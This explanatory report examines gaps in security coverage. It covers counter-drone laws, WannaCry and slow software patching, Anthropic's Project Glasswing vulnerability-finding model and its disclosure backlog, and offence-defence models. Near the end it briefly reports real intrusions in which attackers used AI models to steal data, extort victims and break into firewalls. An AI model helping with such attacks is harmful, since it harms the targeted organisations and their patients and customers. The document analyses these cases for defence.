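There is good evidence that the laser caused the closures. Officials told reporters so at the time, and *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico* (Ding, 2026) quotes the military as saying that the tests would "specifically address FAA safety concerns". The FAA cleared the lasers in April. By September, according to CBS News (2026), one laser had brought down 11 drones in under two weeks, and military officials reported a 75% fall in drones probing the border. Two weeks is too short to show whether the smugglers gave up or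 moved to another stretch of the border.

Federal agencies made these mistakes despite having far more experience than a county sheriff will have. This is a strong argument for the rule's requirement to tell air traffic control, which adds little work for officers because they can do it after switching the system on.

The privacy objection concerns detection more than interception. The government expects about 1,500 agencies to certify for detection within two years. DroneXL argues that this would produce a near-constant record of small aircraft across the country, collected by hundreds of agencies with equipment from a list the public cannot read. The rule limits what agencies may do with the data, and Wiegmann told the Senate that the Justice Department's equipment collects serial numbers and positions, not text messages or phone calls. But each agency attests to its own privacy policy,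 so the protection will depend largely on how often anyone checks compliance. The public filed more than 46,000 comments on the rule before the deadline in September.

### Law, rules and training

Three delays kept the equipment away from most games.

| Delay | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the law | April 2022, when the White House proposed powers for local police | 18 December 2025 | 3 years and 8 months |
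| Writing the rules | 18 December 2025 | 1 July 2026 | 6½ months |
| Training people | December 2025, when the first class graduated | Still under way | At least several years |

The modest 2022 proposal would have let local police use approved detection equipment and allowed up to 12 agencies a year to try stopping drones. Instead of passing it, Congress extended the federal agencies' existing powers 12 times without changing them. Those powers lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025. Willoughby (2025) told the Senate that the short extensions had made it hard for DHS to fund new programmes, so the delay also slowed agencies that already had counter-drone powers.

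Regulators had 180 days to write the rule and missed the deadline by about two weeks, which is quick for a regulation involving so many agencies. But the Act had passed only six months before the tournament, so even a rule issued on time would have come after the first match. The equipment also needed approval, and on 2 July the FCC gave local police temporary permission to transmit on the necessary frequencies and waived its usual rules on selling and importing the listed devices.

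Changing the law earlier would not have been enough by itself. The FBI protected World Cup matches with its own agents and deputised local officers, which it could do without the new rule. With more money and supervisors, it could probably have covered more games this way. Another law firm, Morgan Lewis, judged in *Preparing for the Next Megaevent* (2026) that this model was unlikely to scale. At the August summit, Willoughby pointed out that there are 300 NFL games and four times as many college games, and that federal officials cannot attend them all.

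Training is now the main constraint. Micheal Torphy, who runs the FBI's drone programme, said in August that about 500 officers had trained since the rule took effect. Most of them probably took the online course, since he had estimated in July that the school would train about 150 people a year. The FBI plans to certify 250 more officers to stop drones by the end of September 2027, which is fewer than one for each of the roughly 340 metropolitan areas Werner counts. Equipment and staff are also expensive, and Torphy put the cost of a local programme that can stop drones at around $500,000.

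If each metropolitan area needs a team of four, enough to have one or two people on duty at a big game, 1,360 officers would be needed. The school had certified 61 by July 2026. At 250 every 14 months, training the rest would take about six years, until the second half of 2032. The powers that Congress gave state and local police expire before then, on 31 December 2031, unless Congress extends them.

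## Software patches: WannaCry and the fixes nobody installed

Legal limits and a shortage of trained officers kept counter-drone equipment away from most American stadiums. Software patches face few such obstacles. The company that made the software usually gives them away and any owner may install them, but many owners do so late or not at all.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something its makers did not intend, such as run a program on someone else's computer. An exploit is code or a technique that uses the flaw, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A good patch has an efficacy close to one against attacks that use that flaw, so the damage depends mostly on coverage on the day of the attack. Releasing a patch also puts owners under time pressure, because attackers can study it to find the flaw.

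### The attack of 12 May 2017

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows file sharing. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit that the US National Security Agency had reportedly written for the flaw. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch came out, a worm called WannaCry began using the exploit to copy itself from one computer to the next without anyone opening a file. It locked the computers it reached and demanded payment to unlock them.

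The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending for Parliament, published the most detailed public account of the damage in its *Investigation* (2017). The report covers England's National Health Service (NHS), which WannaCry hit hard but did not specifically target. Worldwide, the worm affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

WannaCry locked computers at 34 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and at 595 family doctors' practices. Another 46 trusts reported disruption but were not counted as infected. Some had shut down their own email and other systems as a precaution, and others could not get patient records or test results from an infected trust. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500. At least 139 patients had an urgent referral for possible cancer cancelled,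 and five trusts sent ambulances elsewhere. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients, and officials said none had paid the ransom.

WannaCry could have done more damage if a security researcher had not activated a "kill switch" on the evening of 12 May. The kill switch was a web address that the worm checked before locking a computer, and once it was active, WannaCry stopped locking machines. Officials later found 21 more trusts whose systems had tried to contact that address. Some may have been infected after the kill switch was activated, while others may only have been investigating the worm.

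Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two regions of the country. NHS England thinks this is because the worm reached those regions earlier in the day, before the kill switch was activated, and not because their security was worse. If so, many trusts that escaped infection were as exposed as the infected ones, and the figure of 34 understates how poor patch coverage was.

### What the trusts had been told

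The government had warned the NHS several times. In 2014 the Department of Health and the Cabinet Office wrote to tell trusts they needed "robust plans" to stop using old software such as Windows XP. In July 2016 two official reviews warned that cyber attacks could cut off access to patient records. NHS Digital, the agency in charge of national health IT, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April 2017 asking trusts to install the patch that would have stopped WannaCry. The Department published its formal response to the 2016 reviews in July 2017, two months after the attack.

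Nobody in central government knew which trusts had acted on the alerts, because there was no formal check. All 88 trusts that NHS Digital inspected before the attack failed, but the inspections were voluntary and it had no power to make trusts fix anything. NHS Digital later concluded that trusts had tended to overestimate how ready they were, and that the ones following its advice were mostly those that already had good security.

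Unsupported software was a smaller part of the problem than these warnings suggest. About 5% of the NHS's computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft no longer released patches. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which a free patch had been available for 59 days before the attack. Microsoft did issue one for XP, but only just after the attack.

Properly managed firewalls, which filter the traffic between a network and the internet, would also have protected trusts' computers, even unpatched ones. Amyas Morse, the head of the National Audit Office, called WannaCry a "relatively unsophisticated attack" that basic security practice could have prevented, in a comment quoted on the *NHS cyber attack* page of the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. This fairly describes what would have worked, but it makes the practice sound easier than it was.

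### Why patching takes so long

A hospital that installs a patch on its booking system without testing it may find that the system no longer runs. Waiting a week can be rational because it lets other users discover such problems first. Suppose a new patch has a 2% chance of breaking the system, at a cost of £100,000, and a week's delay cuts this chance to 0.5%. The delay saves £1,500 on average. If a successful attack would cost £1 million, waiting makes sense as long as the chance of one during that week is below 0.15%. These numbers are invented, but waiting is harder to justify as attackers get faster.

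Patches also cost time. Many take effect only after a restart, and a hospital's computers are in use day and night.

Owners cannot patch some equipment themselves. MRI scanners and other medical machines had Windows XP built into them, and usually only the supplier could update them. NHS England and NHS Digital said suppliers' support was often poor. Trusts could have cut these machines off from the rest of the network, but staff would then have had to carry results around by hand. WannaCry infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the NHS total, and trusts disconnected others to protect them.

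An organisation must also know what computers it has. The Department had little central information about trusts' computers, so investigators from the National Crime Agency had to collect it site by site after the attack. Larger trusts were infected more often, and 23 of the 34 infected trusts employed more people than the median trust. Some told the auditors that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows, some of which Microsoft no longer supported. The auditors found no clear link between infection and inspectors' ratings of a trust's leadership, though the inspectors had not assessed computer security.

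The fifth reason is that an owner who doesn't patch bears only part of the harm. A car without an immobiliser mainly puts its own owner at risk, but an unpatched computer can infect its neighbours, and the 46 disrupted trusts show how far the harm can spread. Suppose that each infected computer can reach 500 others, inside its own organisation and in connected ones, and that 98% of them have the patch. Each infected computer then infects ten others, and the worm keeps spreading until it runs out of unpatched machines. Patching alone would stop this worm only if coverage exceeded 99.8%. If firewalls cut the number of computers within reach to 20, 98% coverage is enough, because each infected computer infects 0.4 others on average and the outbreak dies out.

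### Measuring how fast owners patch

Administrators were slow to install fixes long before WannaCry. In July 2002 the makers of OpenSSL, software that web servers use to encrypt traffic, announced a serious flaw and a fix for it. Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, listed vulnerable servers straight after the announcement and probed each one regularly to see whether its administrator had installed a fix. Two weeks later, more than two thirds of them were still vulnerable.

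In September 2002 a worm called Slapper began exploiting the flaw. Administrators responded differently to the worm than they had to the announcement, but in November Lemos (2002), in *Security holes aren't being filled*, reported that three in ten of the servers were still vulnerable. Conditions for patching were close to ideal, since the flaw was well publicised, the fix was free, and servers on the public internet have administrators whose job includes patching.

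The largest recent measurement comes from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Verizon, an American telecoms company, collects incident records every year from nearly a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers. The report covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. It counts an incident as a breach only if someone unauthorised definitely obtained data.

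Attackers first got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of these breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, making this the most common method for the first time. The percentages leave out breaches caused by staff errors or by insiders misusing their access. Stolen or guessed passwords, previously the most common method, fell from 22% to 13%, though the figure would have been 16% without a new category that Verizon added.

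Verizon also gathered more records than before from large extortion and espionage campaigns. These campaigns often use one flaw against many victims, so they may have raised the share for exploited vulnerabilities. The ranking is probably still right, because Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found exploits in first place in its own investigations for the sixth year running, at 32%.

Verizon's patching figures come from data on more than 13,000 organisations and cover only flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps this list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Verizon counts a flaw as fully fixed only when an organisation has patched every machine that has it.

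| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed flaws that organisations fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Listed flaws that organisations did not fix at all | 12% | 16% |
| Median time from detection to full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Listed flaws to fix, median organisation | 11 | 16 |

The median of 43 days makes patching look faster than it was, because it can include only flaws that organisations finished fixing. They fully fixed just 26% of the flaws, though some had turned up late in the year and left little time for a fix. An organisation that took 43 days to install the patch in 2017 would have finished about two weeks before WannaCry, but most organisations would not have finished.

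The drop from 38% to 26% may reflect the rise in the number of flaws, shown in the last row of the table, rather than growing carelessness. Fixing 38% of 11 flaws means fixing about four, and so does fixing 26% of 16. This arithmetic is rough because it combines a median with an overall average, but it fits Verizon's view that organisations have a limited capacity to patch and that the number of flaws is outgrowing it.

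Data from the security company Qualys supports this. Over four reporting cycles, Qualys contributed more than a billion anonymised records, each covering one flaw on one machine (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Verizon used them to plot the share still open over time. The table shows the figures after 28 days. The 2022 percentage and the 2024 total are calculated from Verizon's other numbers.

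| Year | Records | Still open after 28 days | Number still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68.7 million | 45% | 31 million |
| 2024 | 295.8 million | 27% | 80 million |
| 2025 | 527.3 million | 35% | 184 million |

Between 2024 and 2025, defenders increased the number of flaws they fixed within four weeks by about 60%, from 216 million to 343 million. But the number of flaws rose by 78%, so the backlog more than doubled. Similarly, more Russian drones got through in the summer of 2025 even though Ukraine intercepted a larger share of them. The figures on flaws come from Qualys, which sells tools for finding and fixing them and so gains when customers worry about them. But its customers already pay for scanning, which suggests that organisations without such tools do worse.

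In every year, organisations left between 60% and 70% of these flaws open a week after detecting them, and about 9% look likely to stay open indefinitely. In 2025, roughly two thirds of the affected machines would still have been open to an attack a week after detection, and about a third after four weeks.

Nobody can patch everything, so the order of patching matters. Verizon looked at about a thousand listed flaws that attackers had used in the past year. Nearly half were under attack almost every day, and 80% of those dated from before 2024, so owners have had about two years to install the patches. Verizon also found that once attackers have left a flaw alone for 30 days, the chance that they return to it drops by about half. After a year, the chance is about the same as for a flaw that nobody has ever exploited. Defenders should therefore patch an old flaw under attack this month before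 a new one that attackers have ignored. This order helps them use a fixed patching capacity well, but that capacity becomes less adequate as AI tools find more flaws.

### Attacks that start before the patch

A patch cannot prevent the first attacks on a zero-day, which is a flaw that attackers use before a patch is available. Security researchers call a flaw an n-day if attackers first use it after the patch is released. Mandiant uses one figure for both, the time to exploit, which is the number of days from the release of a patch to the first known attack. It is negative for zero-days.

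The average time from patch to exploitation was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025. The average can be negative even if some owners had plenty of time to install the patch. If attackers used three flaws 30 days before the patch, 10 days before it and 19 days after it, the mean would be −7 days.

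In 2018 an organisation that needed 43 days to install a patch would have finished 20 days before the average exploited flaw came under attack. In 2025 it would have been exposed for about 50 days, seven before the patch came out and 43 after. The time between patch and attack varies enormously from flaw to flaw, and attackers never use most flaws.

Some of the dates in the series are estimates because victims rarely publish the date of the first attack, as CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes of the 2023 figures. The average that year was five days. Better detection may also explain part of the trend, because investigators who find older traces of an attack move its starting date back. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), at Google, counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Attackers used fewer zero-days in 2025 than in 2023, even though the average time to exploit had fallen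 by 12 days. A few attacks that went unnoticed for months could have moved the average that far.

A patch released after attacks have begun still protects people. In 2025 at least two groups of attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint Server before Microsoft had patched them, and at least three more did so after the patches came out in late July. Owners who patched at once could have escaped the later groups, though not the first two. Of the 138 exploited flaws that Mandiant studied from 2023, 41 were first exploited after a patch was available. Attackers were most likely to begin exploiting these within a month of the patch, and had begun exploiting nearly all of them within six months, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Fast patching would have protected many owners in those 41 cases, and everyone whom attackers had not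 yet reached in the other 97.

### Automatic updates and legal deadlines

Patching is faster for phones and web browsers, which usually download and install their own updates. Their makers can therefore protect most users without relying on each one to act. Apple could also do this with its activation lock, but Hyundai and Kia needed owners to act to get their anti-theft software.

*The Attack of the Clones* covers the patching of 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten popular programs, four of them browsers, on 8.4 million Windows computers. Programs that updated themselves had significantly shorter median times to patch. The paper also describes how a flaw can remain on a computer after an automatic update, because another program may contain the same faulty code or the computer may hold an old second copy of the updated program.

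Automatic updates suit phones better than hospitals. A phone can restart at night, and a bad update leaves one person without a phone. A hospital may run hundreds of programs that depend on one another, and an automatic update reaches all its computers before the staff can test it. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and airlines. The disruption lasted a day for most of them, however, and releasing updates to a small group of machines first would catch many such mistakes.

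Governments can also set deadlines. Since November 2021 a directive has required US civilian federal agencies to fix the flaws in CISA's catalogue by set dates, initially within two weeks for recent ones. Verizon's data shows little sign that such pressure speeds up patching in the first week, since the share of flaws fixed by day seven barely moved over three years of what Verizon calls "mandate pressure". But this is a weak test, because the directive binds only a few of the organisations in Verizon's sample. A good test would compare federal agencies with similar organisations that have no deadline, before and after 2021.

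The NHS response to WannaCry is limited evidence that it helps to check whether patches have been installed. On 12 May 2017 officials told every trust to confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch or repaired the damage. NHS England also worked with the IT suppliers that family doctors use, and by the evening of Sunday 14 May, 44% of practices had the necessary patches. Some must have had them already, and news of the worm was a stronger incentive than the deadline. Still, officials had sent two alerts in the previous two months without asking anyone to reply.

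If the median organisation can fully fix only about four listed flaws a year, a deadline may change which four it fixes, but the others will stay open unless it hires more people or sets more of its machines to update automatically.

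## Project Glasswing: AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

Organisations were already failing to fix most of the flaws on CISA's list when AI systems became good at finding new ones. On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders an unreleased model so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The model found a great many flaws, but repairs have been much slower. Anthropic publishes a running count, so outsiders can see how far behind the repairs are.

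### Giving defenders the model first

The model, Claude Mythos Preview, is a general-purpose system that is very good with code. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), it can surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Both now have patches.

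Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, often depends on volunteers.

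The partners quickly found more flaws than usual. By 22 May they had found over 10,000 rated high or critical in severity. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it moved the members into a larger programme with three levels of access for qualifying security professionals.

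### From candidates to patches

Anthropic itself also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. In these projects, the people who find a flaw are not the people who fix it. The model identifies a possible flaw, and one of six outside security firms reproduces it and judges how serious it is. Someone then writes a report for the project's maintainers, who design and release a patch, and users install it. Some maintainers prefer to get unchecked findings, which Anthropic sends to them directly.

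Coopersmith (2026) recorded the first published totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, and to its knowledge the maintainers had patched 97 of them, or 6%. Anthropic wrote in its progress report of the same date, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that several maintainers were severely short of capacity and that some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Maintainers were already coping with a flood of poor bug reports that other people had generated with AI.

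The figure of 97 makes the maintainers look slower than they were. By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the developer 90 days before publishing it, and most of those deadlines had not yet passed. Anthropic also thought its count left out some patches, because maintainers do not always announce them. But it conceded that the low number also reflected "a genuine problem", since its reports were adding to an overloaded system.

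Newer figures come from the disclosure page that Anthropic (2026) keeps up to date.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws without a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

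Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled.

The 90-day deadline can no longer explain most of this. By November, every report in the May total was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from that total, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no patch. The real share is probably higher, because some of the patches must have fixed flaws that Anthropic reported later.

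Some of the early reports were surely mistaken, since 1,129 of the 1,596 were sent unchecked. But the security firms confirm 94% of the findings they review, so false alarms can explain the shortfall only if the unchecked reports were far less accurate. Patches that Anthropic doesn't know about could explain more of it.

Checking the findings takes time too. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of these had been sent to maintainers. Some of the rest are duplicates. Anthropic says it is holding back many real flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them. Sending them all at once would not help maintainers who cannot keep up with the reports they already get, but nobody can start on a fix until a report arrives.

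Companies that repair their own code move much faster because they don't have to notify anyone or wait for volunteers. Anthropic sells a tool called Claude Security, which scans a company's software and proposes fixes. In the tool's first three weeks, customers used it with a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

Maintainers' patches also protect users only once users install them. Anthropic warns on its page that its count does not show whether users have installed the patches, and ordinary organisations are slow to do so.

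### Totals that do not match

In June the security expert Bruce Schneier accepted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that the model was finding real flaws, some of them dangerous, but he saw "something fishy about the data". He objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic would not release details.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, checked the data more closely. Besides totals, Anthropic publishes a ledger with one entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. An entry begins as a coded fingerprint of the finding. Anthropic reveals the project and the flaw once the disclosure window closes, and outsiders can then use the fingerprint to check that it did not change the finding.

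*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in June the ledger showed 27 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's announcement referred to 88 published advisories. Nearly five months into the project, after Anthropic had updated the ledger, the totals page showed 421 patched flaws and the ledger showed 202, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

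Anthropic withholds the identifiers of flaws whose disclosure window is still open, which would explain why the ledger listed fewer advisories than the totals page. That policy does not obviously explain the missing fixes, because an entry should show its status as soon as the report has gone out. The fixes are most likely missing because Anthropic was slow to update the ledger, which it had done only twice, in bulk. Outsiders could confirm fewer than half of the patches that Anthropic counted.

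Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that more than 91% of the findings it checked were real, because the ledger had more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). But the 245 were 9% of all 2,736 entries, about what Anthropic's rate implies. Most of the other entries were still open, so the final share of withdrawals could be higher. Anthropic's rate also counts real bugs that someone else had already reported or that the maintainer will not fix, so it overstates how many reports are useful. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, cut a list of five reported flaws to one.

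His evidence on severity is stronger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories and the maintainers only 51.3%. Maintainers may play down faults in their own work, but a gap this wide matters in practice. People who can fix only some flaws need to know which to fix first, and a rating that marks nine in ten as urgent doesn't help them much.

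### What more searching does to attackers and defenders

This matters because defenders do not always gain from better searching if the flaws go unpatched. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford University, examined how the offence-defence balance changes when both sides invest more, and worked out when defenders gain.

Their model of software counts the flaws that attackers know about and defenders do not. A system contains N flaws. The attacker's effort, A, is the number of flaws the attacker can expect to find, and D is the same for the defender. Neither can find more than N. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker has found is

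min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of flaws the defender has missed. Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides search equally hard. If each finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 flaws that the defender does not know about, because the two have probably found different ones. That number rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten.

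More searching therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "offensive-then-defensive" scaling. It happens because the number of flaws is finite, and defenders who search hard enough eventually find them all. They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in its line that a larger army could fill. They doubted that it applies to missile defence, since a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors.

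The software model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws until none remain. The second assumption is the most doubtful, because developers write new code every day. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders would have to find flaws faster than new ones appear.

Their first assumption may be too pessimistic about defenders. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, leaving attackers with fewer that defenders have missed. Glasswing offers a little evidence of such overlap. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, presumably because someone else had found them first.

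### Adding the repair

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a flaw as closed once the defender has found it. That works for counting zero-days, but WannaCry used a flaw that had been public for weeks. The simplification below, which is not theirs, adds the chance that a fix reaches the computers people use.

Suppose that each side finds a given flaw with probability s, and that a flaw the defender finds is fixed in use with probability q. The attacker can exploit the flaw if the attacker finds it and the defender has not both found and fixed it. The first has probability s and the second 1 − sq, so the chance of an exploitable flaw is

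s(1 − sq)

| Chance that each side finds the flaw (s) | Every found flaw fixed (q = 1) | Nine in ten fixed (q = 0.9) | Half fixed (q = 0.5) | A quarter fixed (q = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

With perfect repair, the risk peaks at 0.25 and then falls to zero, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. If defenders fix nine in ten of the flaws they find, the risk peaks at about 0.28 and falls to 0.1. In general, it peaks at s = 1/(2q). When q is one half or less, this peak is at or beyond the maximum of s = 1, so the risk never falls, however thoroughly both sides search.

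For open-source software, q is the chance that the maintainers release a patch multiplied by the chance that the owner then installs it before an attack. If maintainers patch 80% of the flaws they hear about and owners install 60% of those patches in time, q is 0.48. Both rates would be better than those Anthropic and Verizon have recorded, but q would still be just below the level at which more searching starts to reduce the risk.

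The formula assumes that both sides search equally well and independently, that all flaws are equally easy to find, and that nobody adds new ones. The last assumption makes it too optimistic. It is also too optimistic because attackers can study a patch to find a flaw they had missed. But it is too pessimistic in assuming that attackers can use any unfixed flaw they find, because this ignores firewalls and other protection.

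If both sides always found the same flaws, the chance would be s(1 − q), which is lower at every level of searching below s = 1. This overlap helps defenders only if they repair the flaws they find. When q is one half, the risk still rises to 0.5 at s = 1.

### The case for a head start

Glasswing follows an approach that policy researchers call differential access, in which developers give an AI system's most dangerous abilities to trusted defenders first and widen access as the risk becomes more manageable. The main argument for it is that attackers will get such abilities anyway, by stealing a model, building one or waiting for a free one to catch up. Defenders would be unprepared when that happens if developers had kept the model from everyone. Releasing it to everyone would give attackers the tool at the same time as defenders, and hospitals and small firms often lack the staff to use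 it.

Giving the right defenders access to the model can also protect people who never use it. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation's developers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update gets the fix, so a few hundred organisations can protect a far larger number of people. Anthropic estimates that, for most of its partners, a major attack on the partner's software could affect more than 100 million people.

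Under the formula, the head start is useful only to the extent that defenders use it to fix flaws. Suppose attackers find a flaw with probability 0.2 and defenders, who have the better model, find it with probability 0.8. If defenders fix 90% of what they find, the chance of an exploitable flaw is 0.2 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.06, and it rises to 0.22 once attackers also reach 0.8. If defenders fix only 12.5%, close to the share of reported flaws that had a patch in November, the chance is 0.18 during the head start and 0.72 after it.

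The adaptation buffer is short. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. On that forecast the buffer, counted from April, lasts between eight and 14 months. At about three patches a day, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the flaws that Anthropic had already reported by November, even if it found no more. Many of those flaws will turn out to be minor, but with a generous allowance for them, fixing the rest would still take longer than the buffer lasts.

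The division of money also looks odd in hindsight. Anthropic offered 25 times as much in free use of the model as it gave to open-source security groups, but the shortage has turned out to be of people who can check and repair flaws. The comparison is a little unfair, since partners also use the model to write patches. Anthropic has said it will steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting patches installed, which is the right response to its own figures.

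Anthropic, a private company, also decides who counts as a trusted defender by setting the security requirements and choosing the partners, and it has a commercial interest in them using its products. It expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need such tools. For now, everyone else depends on the partners' patches and, as Schneier complained, has to take much of the programme's success on trust.

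### Firms that relied on being overlooked

A head start for software makers does least for organisations that are slow to install patches. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call these "trailing-edge" organisations. They also run old software and employ few security staff. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks of release.

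Garfinkel and Dafoe's later stage, in which defenders gain, arrives only if defenders keep investing. Murphy and Stone argue that trailing-edge organisations will not do so in time. Until now, neglecting security has been fairly rational for them, because there were many more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers, and attackers chose the targets that paid best. If breaking into a small firm takes $10,000 of skilled labour and yields $3,000 on average, nobody will bother. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same firm becomes worth attacking, even though its defences have not changed.

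They expect AI to cut the cost of attacks by replacing much of the attackers' labour and by letting less skilled people attempt them. They also think it will make attackers harder to identify, since investigators rely on attackers' habits and reused tools.

The breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting agency, is their example of how an organisation can fail even after a warning. In March 2017 the makers of some open-source software that Equifax used announced a serious flaw. Equifax told its staff and finished patching within days, but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. The company took 76 days to notice. Years before, an audit had recommended automatic patching and an accurate inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had done neither.

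Equifax already had the patch it needed, so more patches would not have prevented its breach. An AI tool that listed every machine and its software might have, and Murphy and Stone accept that AI will help defenders too. Small firms can also move to cloud services, where a large provider does most of the patching. The argument's weakness is that it rests on surveys and the economics of crime, and firms may change faster than before once they see others around them attacked.

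Companies have since documented a few intrusions in which AI did much of the work. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and extort money from them. In November 2025 it described an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that its model had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of decisions. The attackers succeeded in only a few cases, and some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check its claims.

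In February 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal using commercial AI tools had broken into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within a few weeks. The attacker moved on to easier targets when defences were better. This case fits Murphy and Stone's forecast best, because the AI mainly let someone of modest skill reach many poorly protected organisations. A handful of cases is too few to judge how common such attacks are, and the companies that reported them could see only what passed through their own services.

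### Proofs that rule out whole classes of flaw

Searching and patching deal with flaws one at a time. In formal verification, someone instead writes a mathematical proof that a program can never behave in a certain way, and a small piece of software called a proof checker tests every step. This used to be far too expensive for almost all software. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

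In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs use. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). That is too much for anyone to read, but people don't need to read it. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) had pointed out that the checker will reject any invalid proof an AI model writes, and the model can try again.

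The project began with existing tests from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that repeatedly feeds odd inputs to small test programs built from open-source libraries and watches for crashes. Such tests try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they can miss a flaw for years, as happened with that line in FFmpeg, which was run five million times. A proof covers every input up to a stated size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 of these test programs will finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Some libraries had bugs that made this false, and Claude had to fix those bugs first. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that some of them had gone unnoticed for years.

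In the earlier model, a proof reduces N, the number of flaws to find. If a class of flaw is absent, it no longer matters how well attackers search for it. Proofs are also of little use to attackers, because a finished proof gives them nothing to exploit, although a failed attempt can reveal a bug. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly argues that rewriting code to remove flaws is not an offensive act, whereas better tools for finding flaws help both sides.

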